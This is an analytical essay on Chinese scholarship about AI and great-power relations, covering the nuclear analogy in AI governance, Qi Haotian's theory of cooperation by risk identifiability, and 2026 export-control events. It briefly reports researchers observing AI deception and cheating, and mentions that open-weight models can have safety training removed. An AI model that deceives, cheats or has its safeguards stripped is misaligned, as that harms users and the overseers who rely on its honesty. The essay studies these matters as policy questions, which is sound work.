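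The best defence of Ding and Jiang is that they set out to study one cause and said so in the title. A Shanghai government grant on AI in American nuclear forces funded the work. A study of one country's weapons can be sound, and American scholars write many about China. The United States also has several times as many nuclear warheads as China, a larger missile defence system and no pledge against using nuclear weapons first. It is the more likely of the two to be able to disarm the other with a first strike, so its AI matters more to that danger. American documents are also easier for Chinese scholars to obtain and safer for them to discuss than Chinese ones.

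This reply works for the first part of the argument, because whether American surveillance endangers Chinese missiles depends on the surveillance and the missiles, not on the Chinese military's AI. It fails for arms races, which Ding and Jiang themselves define as action and reaction. They show China reacting to the United States but never the reverse, although much American military AI is justified as a response to China. Zeng found that each country treats the other's progress as the source of instability and its own as the remedy, and Ding and Jiang's article is a clear example. The reply also doesn't support the recommendation to build up Chinese forces, which needs some account of how Washington would respond.

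Caution alone cannot explain the omission, because other Chinese scholars have written about both sides. *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* (Cai, 2019) presents China, Russia and the United States as competitors in a possible new cold war. *'Smart' warfare and China–U.S. stability* (Qi, 2022) describes both militaries as expecting an AI revolution and becoming dependent on the technology. Qi wrote about the subject in a similarly even-handed way in 2026. These works all appeared in English for foreign readers. Ding and Jiang wrote in Chinese for a domestic policy audience, for whom the American threat may be the more useful side to describe.

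## Should AI be governed like nuclear technology? A Chinese case against the analogy

Ding and Jiang applied a concept from the nuclear age to AI. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who also work in Shanghai, think strategists make nuclear comparisons too readily. Their 2025 article, "Crossing the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy", is mainly about the proposal that governments should control AI as they learned to control nuclear technology, by limiting who may have it and creating an international agency to oversee it. Su and Jia think this proposal rests on a misunderstanding of AI and would do harm if governments acted on it.

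### The case for the analogy

The best-known defence of the analogy is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. They note that no state used a nuclear weapon in war in the 78 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that only nine states had any in 2023. They credit this success to American leadership and to interests that Washington and Moscow discovered they shared while each was still trying to win. Neither wanted other countries or terrorists to get the bomb, so the two governments exchanged information on guarding their arsenals and brought about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Kissinger and Allison thought that only the United States and China could train the most advanced AI models, so the two had a short time to agree on limits. They wanted a summit, a joint advisory group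 of scientists and eventually an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

They did not think AI was much like a bomb, because companies lead its development, software is harder to count than warheads, and AI advances too fast for decades of negotiation. They also rejected calls to pause AI or put it under a world authority, which in their view repeat nuclear plans from the 1940s that failed because no great power would give up that much sovereignty. Allison later made the modest version of the claim in *National Insecurity of AI* (2024), that nuclear weapons are the most recent case of anyone trying to manage a technology that could kill millions.

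Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, argues from computer science. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, includes a rough formula for the probability of catastrophe:

*P = A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D)*

*A* is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. *B* is the chance that someone then orders it to do something catastrophic, *C* the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and *D* the chance that existing defences hold. The square bracket gives the chance that at least one of the events in *B* and *C* happens, and both chances depend on how many people have access. As an invented example, suppose ten thousand people have access and each independently has a one in ten thousand chance of misusing the system. The chance that at least one of them does so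 is about 63 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent if only ten people have access. Bengio writes that cutting access a thousandfold would cut the overall risk by almost as much.

He therefore argues that developers should consider keeping the code and parameters of large general systems private if someone could turn them into weapons, and that the most powerful systems should ideally belong to neutral international organisations, "a combination of IAEA and CERN". He would restrict only superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and wants most AI research to stay open. He knows that software, unlike plutonium, is easy to get, but he takes this as a reason to worry more about AI.

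The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave the idea its largest audience. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body. Su and Jia say he was calling for an agency like the IAEA and drawing on Kissinger and Allison. But he spoke on 18 July 2023, almost three months before Kissinger and Allison's article came out, and the IAEA was only one of the models he named, along with the civil aviation organisation and the climate panel. He also warned that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace.

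These people already know that AI differs from uranium, so Su and Jia have to make the harder case that the differences are serious enough to undermine the policies.

### How the two technologies differ

Su and Jia begin with why the comparison appeals to international relations scholars. A standard theory holds that power moves to whichever country first masters the leading technology of its age, as Britain did with steam-powered textiles and Germany with chemicals. Under that theory, AI and nuclear technology belong in the same category. Su and Jia respond by citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who stresses how widely a technology spreads through the economy. Electrification, for example, took about fifty years to raise productivity. If most of the gain comes from this spread, rules designed to prevent it sacrifice far more economic benefit with AI than they did with the bomb.

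Su and Jia also argue that AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a few well-defined uses, while AI developers build on one another's published work and often learn what a model is good for only after people try it. Su and Jia liken AI to solar power, borrowing a distinction from Denis Hayes, the American environmentalist who organised the first Earth Day. Hayes wrote in 1977 that nuclear power needed a centralised authority because its free spread would do irreparable harm, while solar power suited loose self-management.

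Their most interesting contrast is about risk and draws on Jia's earlier work on regulating algorithms. Nuclear regulators face *information asymmetry*, meaning that they know what the dangers are but not where they are. With AI, the problem is *shared ignorance* (共同无知), meaning that nobody, including the regulator, can accurately foresee what the dangers will be or where they will appear.

Su and Jia give no examples, but nuclear inspections and Auto-GPT can illustrate their point. An IAEA inspector knows what a few kilograms of plutonium can do, but not whether the government being inspected has hidden some. The government does know, and seals, cameras and surprise visits can narrow that gap. Auto-GPT, a program that Bengio mentions, turned ChatGPT from a system that answered questions into an agent that pursued goals. Nobody at OpenAI knew everything people would go on to do with such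 agents, so no inspection could have uncovered it.

The same contrast affects relations between great powers. Nuclear rivals knew what they were competing over and which outcomes both had to prevent, so they could cooperate against proliferation while still competing. AI rivals compete in many fields at once and have not agreed on a minimum level of safety.

From these differences, Su and Jia conclude that AI and nuclear technology need different controls. They argue that nuclear technology calls for central authority and strict supervision, whereas AI already has a regime complex, a patchwork of overlapping arrangements. They see little reason to expect the European Union, the United States, Britain and China to converge on one system. The tools in use include rules graded by risk, audits, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under supervision. This is the weakest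 of the contrasts, because what governments have managed to do so far is little evidence of what the risks require. An observer in 1950 could have said much the same about nuclear weapons, since the American plan for an international authority had failed and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was eighteen years away.

### The disruptive-technology error

Su and Jia think the analogy leads people into two mistakes. One is to infer that AI and nuclear technology resemble each other because both are "disruptive". They are alike in that each stands out from the other technologies of its time. Su and Jia call this a "similarity of differences" and suspect that it is among the most misleading grounds for an analogy. The ostrich is the largest bird and the blue whale the largest mammal, but studying whales doesn't teach anyone how to keep ostriches.

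They expect comparing AI with the bomb to have several bad effects. The comparison helps create the belief that AI will remake the world order, and that belief then seems to justify the comparison. The belief also draws money and talent away from other fields, so a country may miss the next important technology. They point out that AI dates from the 1950s and 1960s and that many people still doubted before 2022 that it would be transformative, which suggests that nobody is good at predicting which technologies will matter.

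Su and Jia put the most stress on rapid securitisation, which makes open source a security question. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download, run and change it. Su and Jia value this because it lets developers everywhere improve the technology. But research that governments regard as vital to national security tends to move into secret projects with few participants, as nuclear research did. Opponents of open models already argue that publishing them helps adversaries. Su and Jia fear that the nuclear comparison will settle this argument in the opponents' favour, slow innovation and widen the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't.

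The fear is reasonable, but Su and Jia do not answer their opponents' main point. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio grants that open-weight models speed up research, including his own group's safety work, and spread power more widely. They still worry him because anyone with the weights can delete the lines of code that contain safety conditions, or train the model a little further until its safety training wears off. The developer cannot then recall the model. This concern does not depend on accepting the nuclear analogy.

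### The Cold War error

The other mistake is to treat the United States and China as a new version of the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet and American blocs hardly traded and competed for dominance in a world with two poles, whereas Su and Jia see many poles today and American and Chinese economies that depend heavily on each other. They think the slogan that one side must "win" the technology race makes cooperation harder and could help bring about an AI arms race. It also leaves out other countries. Governments that remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty froze the list of nuclear powers may rush to develop AI before a similar treaty shuts them out.

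Su and Jia add that Cold War controls worked because bombs need rare materials and large plants, and because the two blocs were fairly separate. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis also helped. AI has had no such crisis, and it depends on algorithms, data and computing power, which they consider harder to contain. Another reason for doubt comes from Jiang, who co-wrote the article on American military AI. Jiang (2026) writes in *What is nuclear order?* that the nuclear order in which Washington and Moscow set the rules has ended, and that nothing has yet replaced it.

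Su and Jia accuse American hawks of deliberately using the Cold War comparison to win support at home for a harder line on China. They do not ask whether anyone in China chooses analogies for similar reasons, though rejecting the Cold War analogy suits China as a target of American export controls.

Their main example of Cold War thinking is the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to keep advanced chips, model weights and cloud computing from China, Russia and others. They predict that such blockades will backfire by pushing rivals to make their own technology. In May 2025, soon after their latest footnotes (30 April), the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

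### Living with uncertainty

Su and Jia want scholars to go back to the technology and describe its risks without the political meanings that the nuclear analogy has added. They observe that uncertainty is normal in international security and argue that people should learn to live with it. They also note that AI is an infrastructure as well as a weapon and may bring stability in some ways. They want experts to calm the public, separate short-term from long-term risks, and stop letting superintelligence and doomsday dominate the discussion. They think governments should decide openly, involve companies and researchers, and use "agile" or "experimentalist" methods, which means trying a rule, watching what happens and revising it.

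They also suggest less frightening comparisons. AI is decentralised, like the internet or biotechnology, and has many uses, like electricity or the steam engine. It is also an ingredient of other products, like aspartame or polyethylene, and food safety might serve as a model for its regulation. Yanzhi Zeng (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn*, offers a more systematic way to choose a comparison, by ranking technologies according to how far they serve both civilian and military purposes. Railways rank high on this scale and nuclear technology ranks low, and AI is surely nearer to the railways.

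Most of this advice is sensible for the great majority of AI systems, but it offers little where the stakes are highest. Trying a rule and revising it works when mistakes are small enough to learn from, and Bengio is concerned with mistakes that are too large for that. The milder comparisons also involve stricter regulation than they first suggest. Companies needed regulators' approval before they could put aspartame in food, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens work under strict controls. These analogies would support licensing for at least some AI models.

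### Can an analogy help if it fits badly?

Much of Su and Jia's criticism was already familiar in the West. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists Western critics who object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from companies and develops unpredictably. She searched only for works in English, so her review could not include articles in Chinese. Su and Jia mainly add the idea of shared ignorance and the attention to securitisation.

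Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy. She finds that most of its uses don't depend on close similarity. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry. It also opens ambitious proposals to discussion, because governments once seriously considered giving atomic weapons to an international body. And it provides warnings, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. One of the studies she reviews concludes that Moscow rejected the American plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. That conclusion fits Su and Jia's argument, and their own worry about latecomers and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good example of a lesson for AI from nuclear history.

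This reply justifies studying nuclear history more than it justifies creating an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. If the comparison is useful mostly as a source of warnings, the agency needs a different justification.

### Chips, copies and a few companies

In the proposals that Hatz reviews, advanced chips would serve the same purpose as enriched uranium and plutonium in nuclear controls, as a scarce physical input that governments can track. The idea has already shaped policy. When the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council were considering arms control as well as competitiveness, according to The Japan Times (2023).

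Su and Jia write that AI has a relatively low technical threshold and spreads easily. That is true of copying a finished model, but only a small group of companies can afford to train a new frontier model, which takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Su and Jia partly concede this in their passage on open source, where they write that controls should apply to the key components through which AI spreads and not to its final forms. They name no component, but chips are the obvious candidate, and a few pages later they condemn the American attempt to control them.

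Su and Jia's discussion of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, shows the same confusion. They concede that DeepSeek may not prove that China has broken through the American blockade, but they say that its openness shows the blockade to be ineffective. Openness shows that nobody can stop a published model from spreading. It is not evidence about whether chip controls slow down the training of the next one.

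The nuclear comparison therefore fits the training of frontier models much better than their release. Training resembles enriching uranium because it needs large facilities and scarce equipment, and few organisations can do it. A published model has no nuclear equivalent, because uranium can't be copied. Su and Jia have a good reply about training. They note that computing power was not a bottleneck before large language models and that nobody can be sure it will remain one. A training method that needed less computing power would weaken controls on chips, and no discovery has weakened controls on uranium in that way.

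Su and Jia also raise a political objection, which some Western analysts share. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* asks whether Washington can persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system while it uses chip controls against China. The two nuclear superpowers already had the bomb when they agreed to keep it from others.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Three events in 2026 can be used to check the argument. In April the American company Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million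 times without detecting it. Anthropic gave access to its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first.

This counts against Su and Jia's argument about concentration, since a single company could decide who used the most capable model of its kind. It also complicates their claim about what drives restriction. Anthropic gave test results as its reasons, and those results would have been grounds for caution even if nobody had ever compared AI with the bomb. Still, Anthropic also argued in the same announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, the language of competition that Su and Jia dislike.

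The evidence on shared ignorance is mixed, since ignorance about AI is real but investigation can reduce it. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so a regulator could not have identified the danger from the model's intended purpose. After testing, however, the company knew a good deal about the danger while outsiders knew much less, and outside inspection can reduce that information asymmetry. Researchers had also foreseen some dangers. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the International AI Safety Report that he chairs, Bengio says that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. The news site lists deception and cheating among the behaviours that researchers now observe.

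The restriction was also shorter and less complete than nuclear secrecy. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. In June it made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, generally available with added safeguards, and in October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals. Access that is graded and revised over time is closer to what Su and Jia recommend than to a non-proliferation treaty.

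### The June export controls

The American government moved faster and with less explanation. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an order setting up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the models became unavailable everywhere, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, but the company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models.

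The order is the best evidence for Su and Jia's prediction of rapid securitisation. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented and says Commerce most likely relied on a power to tell companies privately that they need a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. If so, officials applied to AI a law written partly with nuclear weapons in mind, which goes further than comparing the two. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complains that the decision was made without formal tests or agreed thresholds, which is roughly what Su and Jia mean by policy made out of fear.

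Some observers suspected instead that the government was singling out Anthropic because it disliked the company, which the Department of War had declared a supply chain risk in February. But the government soon put pressure on a competitor too. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could hand Chinese competitors a victory. Su and Jia expect this kind of backfiring, but so far it is only a forecast. Commerce let Anthropic restore its models on 1 July. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, described the review system as licensing in all but name and noted that the government had still not published its text.

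The June order is also evidence against Su and Jia's view that AI is too diffuse for central control. A single letter to Anthropic was enough to get two of the world's most capable models switched off within hours or days, because they ran on servers the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would have achieved very little.

The pressure on open-source models that Su and Jia predicted did not come in June, again because both companies' models were closed. So far it has come mostly as legal argument. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.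 If American open models stay free of controls, the reason may be constitutional law more than any move away from the nuclear analogy.

### China's October draft

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

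The exemption is consistent with Su and Jia's view on openness. Chinese officials evidently see little point in controlling what anyone can download, and they want to keep open-source exports easy. They may have reached this view independently of scholars, since China's best models are open and their popularity abroad helps Chinese companies. The draft also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of use that the American order in June cut off.

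But the rest of the draft is awkward for the article. Su and Jia treat technology blockades as a product of American Cold War thinking, yet under the draft Beijing decides which AI technologies are too sensitive to export without permission. A government can evidently adopt export controls without believing that AI is like nuclear weapons, simply because it doesn't want to give a rival something valuable. Exporters already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

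## Why states cooperate on some AI risks and compete over others: a Peking University theory

In May 2026, the Chinese and American presidents agreed to start government talks on AI. The next month, Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. The relationship between the two governments is hard to place on a single scale from competition to cooperation because they are doing both at once.

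Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote his 2025 article "Beyond Dualism" to replace that scale. He points out that even allies mix cooperation and competition. The United States works far more closely on military AI with its Five Eyes intelligence partners than with other allies, and has had friction with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea over chips and chipmaking equipment. Qi attributes this mix to the AI risks themselves. He argues that some risks push governments, companies and bodies such as the European Union to work together, and others drive them apart.

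### Level and identifiability

Qi describes each risk by two variables. The first, the *level of risk* (风险水平), is how much harm an AI system could do. He rates it high for weapons, power grids, water supply, medical care and sensitive personal data, and low for music recommendations, warehouse stock control and most uses in schools. Some regulators measure risk by multiplying harm by probability. Qi mostly leaves probability out because it overlaps with his other variable. An AI system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage to a power grid has the same expected loss, $1 million, as one that is certain to waste $1 million in a warehouse, but Qi would rate the grid system high and the warehouse system low.

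*Identifiability* (风险可识别度) is how likely people are to detect a risk. Coding errors, data leaks and hardware faults score high because developers can find many of them early with tests, audits and monitoring. Risks score low when they come from long use, unfamiliar surroundings or interactions between systems. Qi's examples include complex military applications, decision-support programs and effects on social ethics.

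He thinks identifiability is close to objective, because the technology and its use determine it. The level of risk depends partly on who is judging, because culture, institutions and power influence what people fear.

| | High level of risk | Low level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to identify | Regulation and prevention (监管防控): cooperation to avoid harm | Joint development (协同发展): cooperation for gain |
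| Hard to identify | Race and confrontation (竞赛对抗): tendency towards conflict | Cautious isolation (谨慎隔离): tendency to decouple |

In this theory, whether states cooperate or compete over an AI risk depends on how identifiable the risk is. If both sides can identify it, they can form the same expectations about it; otherwise, each suspects the other. The level of risk then affects what form the cooperation or competition takes.

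When a danger is serious and easy to see, even governments that distrust each other have reason to share information and plan for emergencies. They do so to prevent mistakes and don't want to develop anything together. When the danger is easy to see but mild, they can go further and open markets or fund joint research.

Relations between states are worst when a risk is serious but hard to see. Each government fears that the other will gain an advantage from AI, and doubts the other's intentions and ability to manage the risk. It therefore builds up its own defences, restricts technology and recruits partners. When a risk is mild and hard to see, governments have little to fight over but also no urgent reason to cooperate, so they keep contact to a minimum, protect their data and avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

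### When two governments see different risks

The table assumes that both sides agree on the level of risk. Qi adds two situations in which they don't.

If the risk is easy to identify, the side that considers it mild wants to cooperate while the other takes precautions, so common rules are hard to write. His example is data security, which worries China and the European Union more than the United States. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States, and the two sides agreed on a replacement only after the United States had strengthened its protections.

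If the risk is hard to identify, the disagreement leads to unequal precautions and more friction. Qi writes that the United States stresses keeping autonomous weapons under control, while Russia sees them as a possible "game changer" and resists international limits. Each country may then misread the weapons the other deploys.

### Qi's five illustrations

Qi puts the control of strategic nuclear risks under regulation and prevention. China and the United States compete over military AI in general, but he points to their presidents' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and to scholars' discussion of a hotline like the Soviet-American one. However, Qi's own definitions put this case in a different category. AI in nuclear command is both a decision aid, which he describes as hard to identify, and a use of AI in military command, which he gives as a typical cause of racing.

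The theory fits the case better if we separate the risks involved. The presidents' agreement addresses a danger that is easy to describe, a machine launching a missile without permission. But a promise of human control does little about a program that gives subtly biased advice to a general, which is much harder to detect.

Qi's main case of joint development is green industry. Farmers use AI to monitor crops, time irrigation and predict pests, and richer countries share data and models with poorer ones. He cites a South Korean programme in Kenya. The case fits the table, but it is a weak test of the theory because South Korea and Kenya are not rivals and would probably cooperate on farming even without AI.

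Qi places military modernization in the race cell and discusses autonomous weapons and AI in cyber attack and defence. He writes that Washington hopes to use machine learning and AI-assisted command to keep its lead in a "high-end war" between great powers. His evidence is all American, as Ding and Jiang's was. Some of it, such as US Navy and Army guidance warning staff that generative AI makes things up, concerns a risk that is not hard to identify. The danger that an out-of-control system starts or widens a conflict supports his classification better, because no laboratory test can reproduce it.

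The race in large language models is also in that cell. Qi cites American claims that the winner will dominate the world's development, and the alarm in Washington over DeepSeek. In 2026, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, intensified the debate in Washington by releasing Kimi K3, according to CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026). But Washington was reacting mostly to how good the Chinese models were. Fear of losing a lead explains that reaction well enough, whether or not the models' dangers are hard to identify.

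Qi's example of cautious isolation is computing's energy use. The International Energy Agency warned in early 2024 that AI could greatly increase demand for electricity, yet governments have mostly acted separately. Qi thinks this is because the problem doesn't directly threaten national security. He adds that efficient models like DeepSeek's may not help, because cheaper computing can increase use so much that total energy consumption rises (the Jevons paradox). This makes the long-term effect uncertain, but utilities meter electricity and the agency was able to publish a forecast. Qi also counts power grids as critical infrastructure, so a reader could use his definitions to put this case in the regulation cell.

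### An invented example: AI that finds software flaws

Qi mentions AI in cyber attack and defence only briefly, so the following invented example shows how his method would apply. Suppose companies in China and the United States each have a model that reads software and finds flaws an intruder could use.

Suppose the American model finds a flaw in a program that controls water pumps in both countries. The level of risk is high because people depend on the water. The flaw is also easy to identify because the model supplies a few lines of code that any engineer can run to crash the program. Qi's theory predicts regulation and prevention. The company would tell the program's maintainers, and the two governments would warn their waterworks even if they cooperated on nothing else. If the flaw were in a free photo editor, it would be just as easy to confirm but would do little damage, and the companies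 might even search such programs together.

Now suppose Beijing wants to know which flaws the American government has found and kept secret. Chinese engineers can't test for that. The risk is high because some of the flaws might expose the power grid to attack, so the theory predicts a race in which each government collects flaws and restricts the sale of its best models. The remaining cell might hold a foreign scanning tool for video games, which could slowly make game studios dependent on one supplier. Each country would probably promote its own tool and do little else.

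The race could get worse if the two governments interpret the same activity differently. One may regard secretly collecting flaws as ordinary espionage while the other regards it as preparation for war. If the American model accidentally entered a Chinese waterworks' network during a routine search and stopped the pumps, China might think the disruption was deliberate. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, warns in the center's essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

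A single technology can therefore fall into all four cells, which is why the theory works better for particular risks than for "AI" or "military AI". Qi's variables measure the harm but leave out whether one side can escape it and inflict it on the other. For example, an American intelligence agency that learns of the pump flaw could secretly repair American waterworks and keep the ability to break into Chinese ones. The risk is serious and easy to identify, yet the agency has a good reason not to cooperate.

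### Are the variables independent?

Qi treats the two variables as independent, writing that they have no obvious internal connection. They are different ideas, but in practice someone has to identify a risk before judging how bad it would be, which makes "low and hard to identify" an awkward category. Complexity may also make a risk both more severe and harder to identify, as it does in a command system that links hundreds of sensors and weapons.

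In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) quotes the American scholar Melanie Sisson's observation that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any type of military crisis caused by AI.

A more serious difficulty is that both variables may depend on the cooperation or competition they are supposed to explain. Friendly governments show each other test results, which makes risks easier to identify, while rivals hide their results. Cooperation would then be a cause of identifiability as well as an effect. The perceived level of risk may also depend on relations between states. Dong Ting (2025) observes in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that defining AI risk has become a field of international competition, in which countries and companies promote the accounts that suit them.

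The properties of a technology also cannot explain why the United States cooperates on military AI with Britain but competes with China, since an autonomous drone is no easier to test in one country than in the other. The identity of the other state seems to matter at least as much as either of his variables.

### What would refute it?

Researchers could test the theory beyond Qi's hand-picked cases by asking engineers to rate how serious and how easy to identify a long list of AI risks are. The engineers would not be told how governments had behaved, and researchers would then compare the ratings with that behavior. It would count against the theory if rivals repeatedly failed to cooperate on serious, easily identified risks, or if they sustained cooperation on serious risks that are hard to identify.

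Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, come closer to this standard. They also use two variables to explain when states can cooperate over a technology, but they examined all 24 types of modern armament on their list instead of a few chosen ones. Their variables are how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Arms control failed for almost every widely used technology whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, including cyber weapons. Inspectors would have had to look so closely that they would have learned other secrets too.

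Both theories predict that states will struggle to cooperate on AI that finds software flaws, but they differ on what would help. Qi expects rivals to shift from racing each other to taking joint precautions as better tests make a danger easier to identify. Vaynman and Volpe's theory implies that better tests would not be enough if a country still had to expose its networks to let a rival check the results.

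This prediction about movement between cells is the most useful part of Qi's theory for testing it, but he weakens it by adding that new technology can also push relations the other way. He gives no rule for predicting which will happen, so he could explain almost any outcome afterwards. The events of 2026 are ambiguous. In April, Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview made the danger of AI hacking much clearer. The presidents' agreement to hold talks followed in May, as Qi would expect, but the American cut-off of foreign users followed in June.

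### How the theory differs from the security dilemma

International relations scholars already had a theory of why states that want only safety end up racing. The American political scientist John Herz named it the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explained why the problem is sometimes mild. Cooperation is easier when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Those two variables produce four possible worlds, so Jervis's framework is also a precedent for the layout of Qi's table.

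Qi's theory differs from the security dilemma mainly in where the danger comes from. In the security dilemma, each state fears the other's weapons. Qi also includes dangers from the technology itself, such as a faulty system that starts a war neither government wanted. Such an accident threatens both sides, which gives them a reason to cooperate that the older theory largely leaves out. Qi's theory also applies to farming and data protection, where nobody is arming. But he says less about how one side's actions provoke the other's, which is the older theory's main strength.

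*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, applies the security dilemma to AI and deals better with the problem of who the other side is. Kot argues that the difficulty of judging a technology's purpose depends not only on its technical features but also on how far the state can direct private companies and how closely civilian and military industry are connected. Washington long approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly strengthen China's armed forces. That distinction became harder to apply as Chinese companies' ties to the state and the military became more difficult to untangle, and the United States moved to restrictions on the whole country.

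According to the theory, Washington can have different relations with London and Beijing over the same chip. Kot warns that a single case cannot show that the theory holds generally. The case also relies mainly on American perceptions, and Chinese officials would describe the same controls as an attempt to hold their country back.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan offers a third explanation of mixed relations in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), which calls the Chinese-American relationship "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争). AI intensifies the struggle for power, but shared supply chains, common dangers and international communities of engineers restrain it. Cai applies these restraints to the relationship as a whole, while Qi expects the relationship to vary from one risk to the next. Qi's approach is more helpful to a diplomat choosing agenda items, but Cai's restraints might explain why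 a quarrel over one technology doesn't ruin the rest of the relationship.

### "Win the race but lose security"

Qi returned to military AI in June 2026 with *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), an essay that appeared both in the CISS collection and on the website China-US Focus. He sorts the subject by level of warfare instead of using his table.

At the tactical level, AI speeds up intelligence, guides uncrewed vehicles and shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Qi thinks states compete most directly here, since each side wants its soldiers and weapons to be faster and smarter than the other's. These uses are fairly limited in scope, though an incident could still spread.

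The operational level covers a whole campaign or region. AI combines information from many sources and helps commanders coordinate ships, aircraft and missiles across the services. The battle could then move too fast for commanders to control, or "seduce" them into escalating. Suppose a Chinese and an American drone collide over the South China Sea. At the tactical level, each side has lost a drone. If both command networks treat the collision as the start of an attack and recommend moving missiles and aircraft within minutes, it becomes a regional crisis at the operational level.

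At the strategic level, Qi shares the usual fears about nuclear retaliation and misjudgement. Qi adds that keeping machines away from the launch button won't be enough, because both countries are building AI into many parts of large systems in which people and machines depend on each other. Governments will therefore have to manage whole systems, not just a few dangerous tools. Qi sees the best basis for cooperation at this level, because both sides fear the consequences. The CISS version of the essay also recommends no-first-use pledges, including mutual ones, in a sentence missing from the website's version.

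Qi warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". Each responds to the other's new weapons with more of its own, and both end up in greater danger. Paul Scharre made part of this argument earlier, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He denied that an AI arms race existed but warned that belief in one could lead competitors to skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems. A country could then lose security through its own faulty weapons even if its rival did not respond, whereas Qi focuses more on the rival's response.

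He then says that this is worse than a simple security dilemma, because both countries hope to use AI to change the status quo in their own favour. Charles Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the familiar spiral of suspicion describes states "seeking only security". Two such states could end the spiral if they could prove their intentions. Proof would help much less if the states really wanted to gain at each other's expense.

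Qi repeats the official position that China does not seek an arms race, but he attributes ambition to both sides, which is notable for a scholar in Beijing. Xiao's 2025 article is closer to the usual Chinese account. Xiao applies Herz's ordinary security dilemma to China and the United States, gives mostly American examples of harmful behaviour, and recommends rebuilding trust.

But Qi offers little evidence for his view of motives, and such evidence would be hard to find. A government that wants only to survive may still try to get ahead, because a lead is the safest position. Military spending looks much the same whether the motive is fear or ambition. Documents on how each government plans to use its advantage would be better evidence, but neither is likely to publish them.

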